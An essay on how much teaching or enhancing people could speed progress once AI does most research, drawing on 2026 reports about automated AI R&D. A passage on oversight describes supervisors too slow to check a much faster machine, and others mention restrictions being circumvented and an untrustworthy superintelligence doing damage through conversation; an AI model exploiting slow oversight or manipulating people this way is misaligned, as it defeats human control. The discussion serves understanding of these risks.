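Improving people's thinking doubles the rate of progress when they do half of the work, adds a third when they do a thousandth, and adds nothing when they do none. When people do 10% of the work, even machines a million times as fast would only raise the speed-up from 9.9 to 10. Handing most of the human steps to machines, so that people do only 1%, would raise it to 91. Anyone who only wanted faster progress would therefore try to replace people before trying to teach them.

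### What the formula leaves out

Some steps involve waiting for things that neither people nor machines can hurry, such as a crop growing or a patient recovering. If 100 of the machines' 900 days were like this, the project would take 200.8 days, a speed-up of 5.0. Having people work twice as fast would raise the speed-up only to 6.6.

A shortage of computers can slow AI research in a similar way, because researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

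labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If machines supplied 1,000 times as much labour but no one added any computers, progress would be about 45 times as fast.

The formula also ignores the time people spend learning. If they took a 50-day course to become twice as fast at 100 days of work, they would finish no sooner than without it. They would gain only if they took the course while waiting for something else, or used what they learned on later projects.

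Fast machines can create new work for people. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes checking the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science. If machines proposed 10,000 hypotheses and one person spent an hour judging each, she would need about five years of full-time work to finish.

The formula's most important omission may be the quality of people's decisions. Reading twice as fast saves a committee a few days, but choosing the right project can save it all the time it would have spent on the wrong one. Teaching people to judge evidence better could therefore speed up progress more than the formula suggests.

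### How much work still needs people

AI companies are trying hard to automate their own research, so they provide some of the best evidence on how small the share of research that depends on people can get. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, AI was making 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind by September. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instructions. For the rest, people had to set the direction, make repeated corrections or rewrite important parts.

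Google counted changes to the code, not hours of work, so h wasn't necessarily 0.88. If a change used to take an engineer eight hours and now takes her 20 minutes of steering, the human-dependent share is only about 4%, even though the change still needs her.

We can get a better idea of h from how much faster people finish. If they work at their old speed, h can't be more than 1 divided by the speed-up. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* mentions a complicated code migration that engineers and AI agents completed six times faster than was possible a year earlier. By that limit, at most about a sixth of the work depended on people.

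Mathematics can be very different. The blogger Dynomight reported being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, and found that understanding had become the limit. By the same calculation, up to two-thirds of the original work still depended on Dynomight. If the share was exactly two-thirds, faster machines would add nothing more, but a teacher who doubled Dynomight's speed of understanding would raise the overall speed-up from 1.5 times to 3 times.

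AI has so far helped much less with understanding than with the work around it. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) wrote in August that AI had only that year become a net benefit to his mathematical understanding, and that its effect was "still relatively small".

At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In the 1,000-day project, people's part likewise grows from 10% of the time to 99%.

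The share of research that depends on humans is falling, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

It is less clear how much all this has sped up AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress hadn't sped up significantly. METR, an outside evaluator, came to a different conclusion about Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell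 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the extra computing power the company would have wanted to give its faster researchers. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. People's present role in AI research is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would need them.

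### What people might keep for themselves

Mathematicians disagree about whether they will still have to supply the ideas. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group, that AI helps with tasks like finding a lemma in a paper but not with other bottlenecks, such as having a good idea. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) expects AI to soon be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive, as a superintelligence would be by definition.

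People would then still want to understand the results, but this would slow progress only if someone had to understand one result before work on the next could start. Machines that prove theorems needn't wait for readers, as the Riemann proof shows. But builders have to wait for an engineer to approve a bridge.

People may keep choosing goals for longer than they keep doing other work. A superintelligence could work out how to build a new railway, and perhaps predict which route residents would choose, but they might still want to make the choice themselves. It could help them choose faster by explaining how each route would affect them. This would speed up a step that people still do, without raising anyone's general ability.

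Similarly, a surgeon's assistant can't consent to an operation on a patient's behalf just because they understand it better. A very good explanation might save the patient an hour of confusion, but she may need a few days to find out whether she still wants the operation.

Laws often slow progress by requiring people to wait, and cleverer people couldn't shorten the wait without changing the law. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one. If a superintelligence could build its successor in a week, even a 60-day wait would make each generation take nearly ten times as long.

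Oversight is the hardest of these to combine with speed. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. If a supervisor took a minute to consider a request from a machine that much faster than her, the machine would have the equivalent of almost two years to think. If she learned to think twice as fast, it would still have almost a year. She would have to pause the machine while she thought, which would make her the slowest part of the system, or let it run and check very little.

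Some people building AI say they want to accept that delay. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has credited the company's recent gains partly to AI that helps to build its successors, but says that people will continue to oversee the process. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement in which senior figures at several leading companies ask the US government to support developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

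Vinge doubted that such restraint could last, since whoever gave it up would gain an economic or military advantage. Restricted work can also move elsewhere, as happened on a small scale at OpenAI in August. The company tightened security on its most capable model, Astra, and the following week researchers used 59% less computing power for training experiments with models of that class. Increased use on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. This shift was probably harmless, but a similar one between companies or countries could defeat the purpose of a rule.

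### Whether better people could keep pace

Vinge thought in 1993 that improving people might be the easier route to superhuman intelligence. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so extending one ought to be easier than designing a new one. Most of his proposals were for people and computers working together, such as letting teams of a person and a program enter chess tournaments. Such teams later beat programs for a while, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

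Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908. Someone might eventually build one as fast as a racing car, but not in time to compete with the Model T. They have implants and biotechnology in mind, and would presumably expect even less from teaching.

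Another advantage machines have over people is that a digital mind can be copied along with everything it has learned, according to i-SCOOP's summary of a Google DeepMind report. Teaching a second surgeon, by contrast, takes about as long as teaching the first, however good the teacher is.

This seems right if machines can do everything. But if machines have to wait for people at some steps, better human thinking may still speed up progress even though people can't keep pace, just as faster airport security checks get passengers away sooner.

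Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people for a different purpose. *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes that, after governments have shut down the companies now racing to build superintelligence, enhanced people spend years or decades working out how to build an AI whose goals are safe. For this work, Yudkowsky and Soares care more about judgement than speed, and they hope that people somewhat more capable than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising and stop believing in clever ideas that don't work.

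With no machine researchers, h would be 1 and progress would go exactly k times as fast as before. But if there were none because governments had prevented superintelligence, it couldn't teach anyone. Its teaching would matter most if it existed but people kept much of the work for themselves, perhaps by letting it teach safety researchers but not design new AI. Those researchers would then have to decide whether to trust a teacher whose honesty they were trying to assess.

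Amodei takes a position between these extremes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that the limits on progress once intelligence was abundant would include slow experiments, missing data, systems too complicated to predict, and laws and habits that people are unwilling to change. He expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, which is about ten times faster. The formula gives roughly the same speed-up if a tenth of the work can't be sped up. Much of that tenth would be waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond, and teaching people wouldn't shorten the wait.

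In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also take seriously the possibility of a century of technological progress in a decade. They worry that governments and other institutions won't speed up to match. A government that once had ten years to respond to a new technology would have one. If officials could understand the problem and agree on a response twice as fast, they could do two years' work in that year. Better teaching would then help people cope with progress even if it didn't make progress faster.

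### Months to learn, billions of pupils

If research went ten times as fast as before, a field would advance as much during a six-month course as it used to in five years. Someone who spent the course learning the field's latest results would finish with out-of-date knowledge. Ways of reasoning, such as probability, would stay useful for much longer, so a superintelligence might teach those first and explain new results only when a person needed them.

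However, the delay is the same for a billion pupils as for one. If a billion people each had four hours of lessons a day, spread evenly around the clock, about 170 million lessons would be going on at any moment. Schools could never find that many good teachers, but the owners of a superintelligence could run that many copies of it if they had enough computers.

Reaching so many people matters most for steps that need broad agreement. Suppose 11 jurors understand the evidence in one day and the twelfth takes four. Because all 12 have to agree, making the twelfth twice as fast saves two days, while making the other 11 twice as fast saves no time. Similarly, a public vote on a new technology may depend more on how well most voters understand the technology than on how brilliant the experts are.

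Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Teaching could avoid this more easily than surgery, since it needs only a phone or a screen, but the superintelligence's owners would have to offer it to everyone. Pupils would also have to use it, and many today hardly talk to their AI tutors.

### How soon direct intervention might arrive

A superintelligence might not have to rely on communication for long. It would be better than any human neuroscientist or engineer, so it could soon design safe implants, drugs or other direct neural interventions that improve thinking more than teaching can. If it made research ten times as fast, 20 years of work on the brain would take two.

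Superintelligence might arrive while brain implants were still crude. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Writing knowledge into the brain would be especially hard because each brain represents concepts in its own way, as *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes.

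A superintelligence might solve that in weeks, but it would then have to show that the solution was safe. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine in two days. US regulators authorised it that December, after trials and other preparations. A superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days of design, though it might also have planned faster trials. An implant could take longer to test, because some harms may appear only after years, and recruiting more volunteers wouldn't make those harms appear sooner.

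The superintelligence could try to replace some trials by simulating the brain. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos would limit this. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend a forecast by only about ten days. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, though no one knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. Chaos may not prevent safety predictions, since regulators need to know how often an implant causes harm, not what each patient will be thinking on a given day. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics are sometimes predictable even when the details aren't.

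Implants would also take time to reach people. Suppose that 10,000 surgical robots each performed ten operations a day. Operating on eight billion people would take 80,000 days, or about 219 years. A million robots could do it in a little over two years, not counting the time needed to build them. A drug would spread faster, so if one could improve thinking, it would probably end the period of communication alone for most people.

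Many people might refuse both, and governments might forbid them, so the period could last two years for eager volunteers and a lifetime for everyone else. Someone who doesn't trust a superintelligence to run a power station is unlikely to let it design something to go in her brain. She might still take lessons from it, although an untrustworthy superintelligence could also do a lot of damage through conversation.

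Demand for faster researchers might also be lower by then. If machines did all the research, people would want better minds for their own sake, and governments would have less reason to hurry the trials.

Two years would still be enough time for six courses of 16 weeks, the length of the Navy's. People who later got an implant would probably also need lessons in how to use it.
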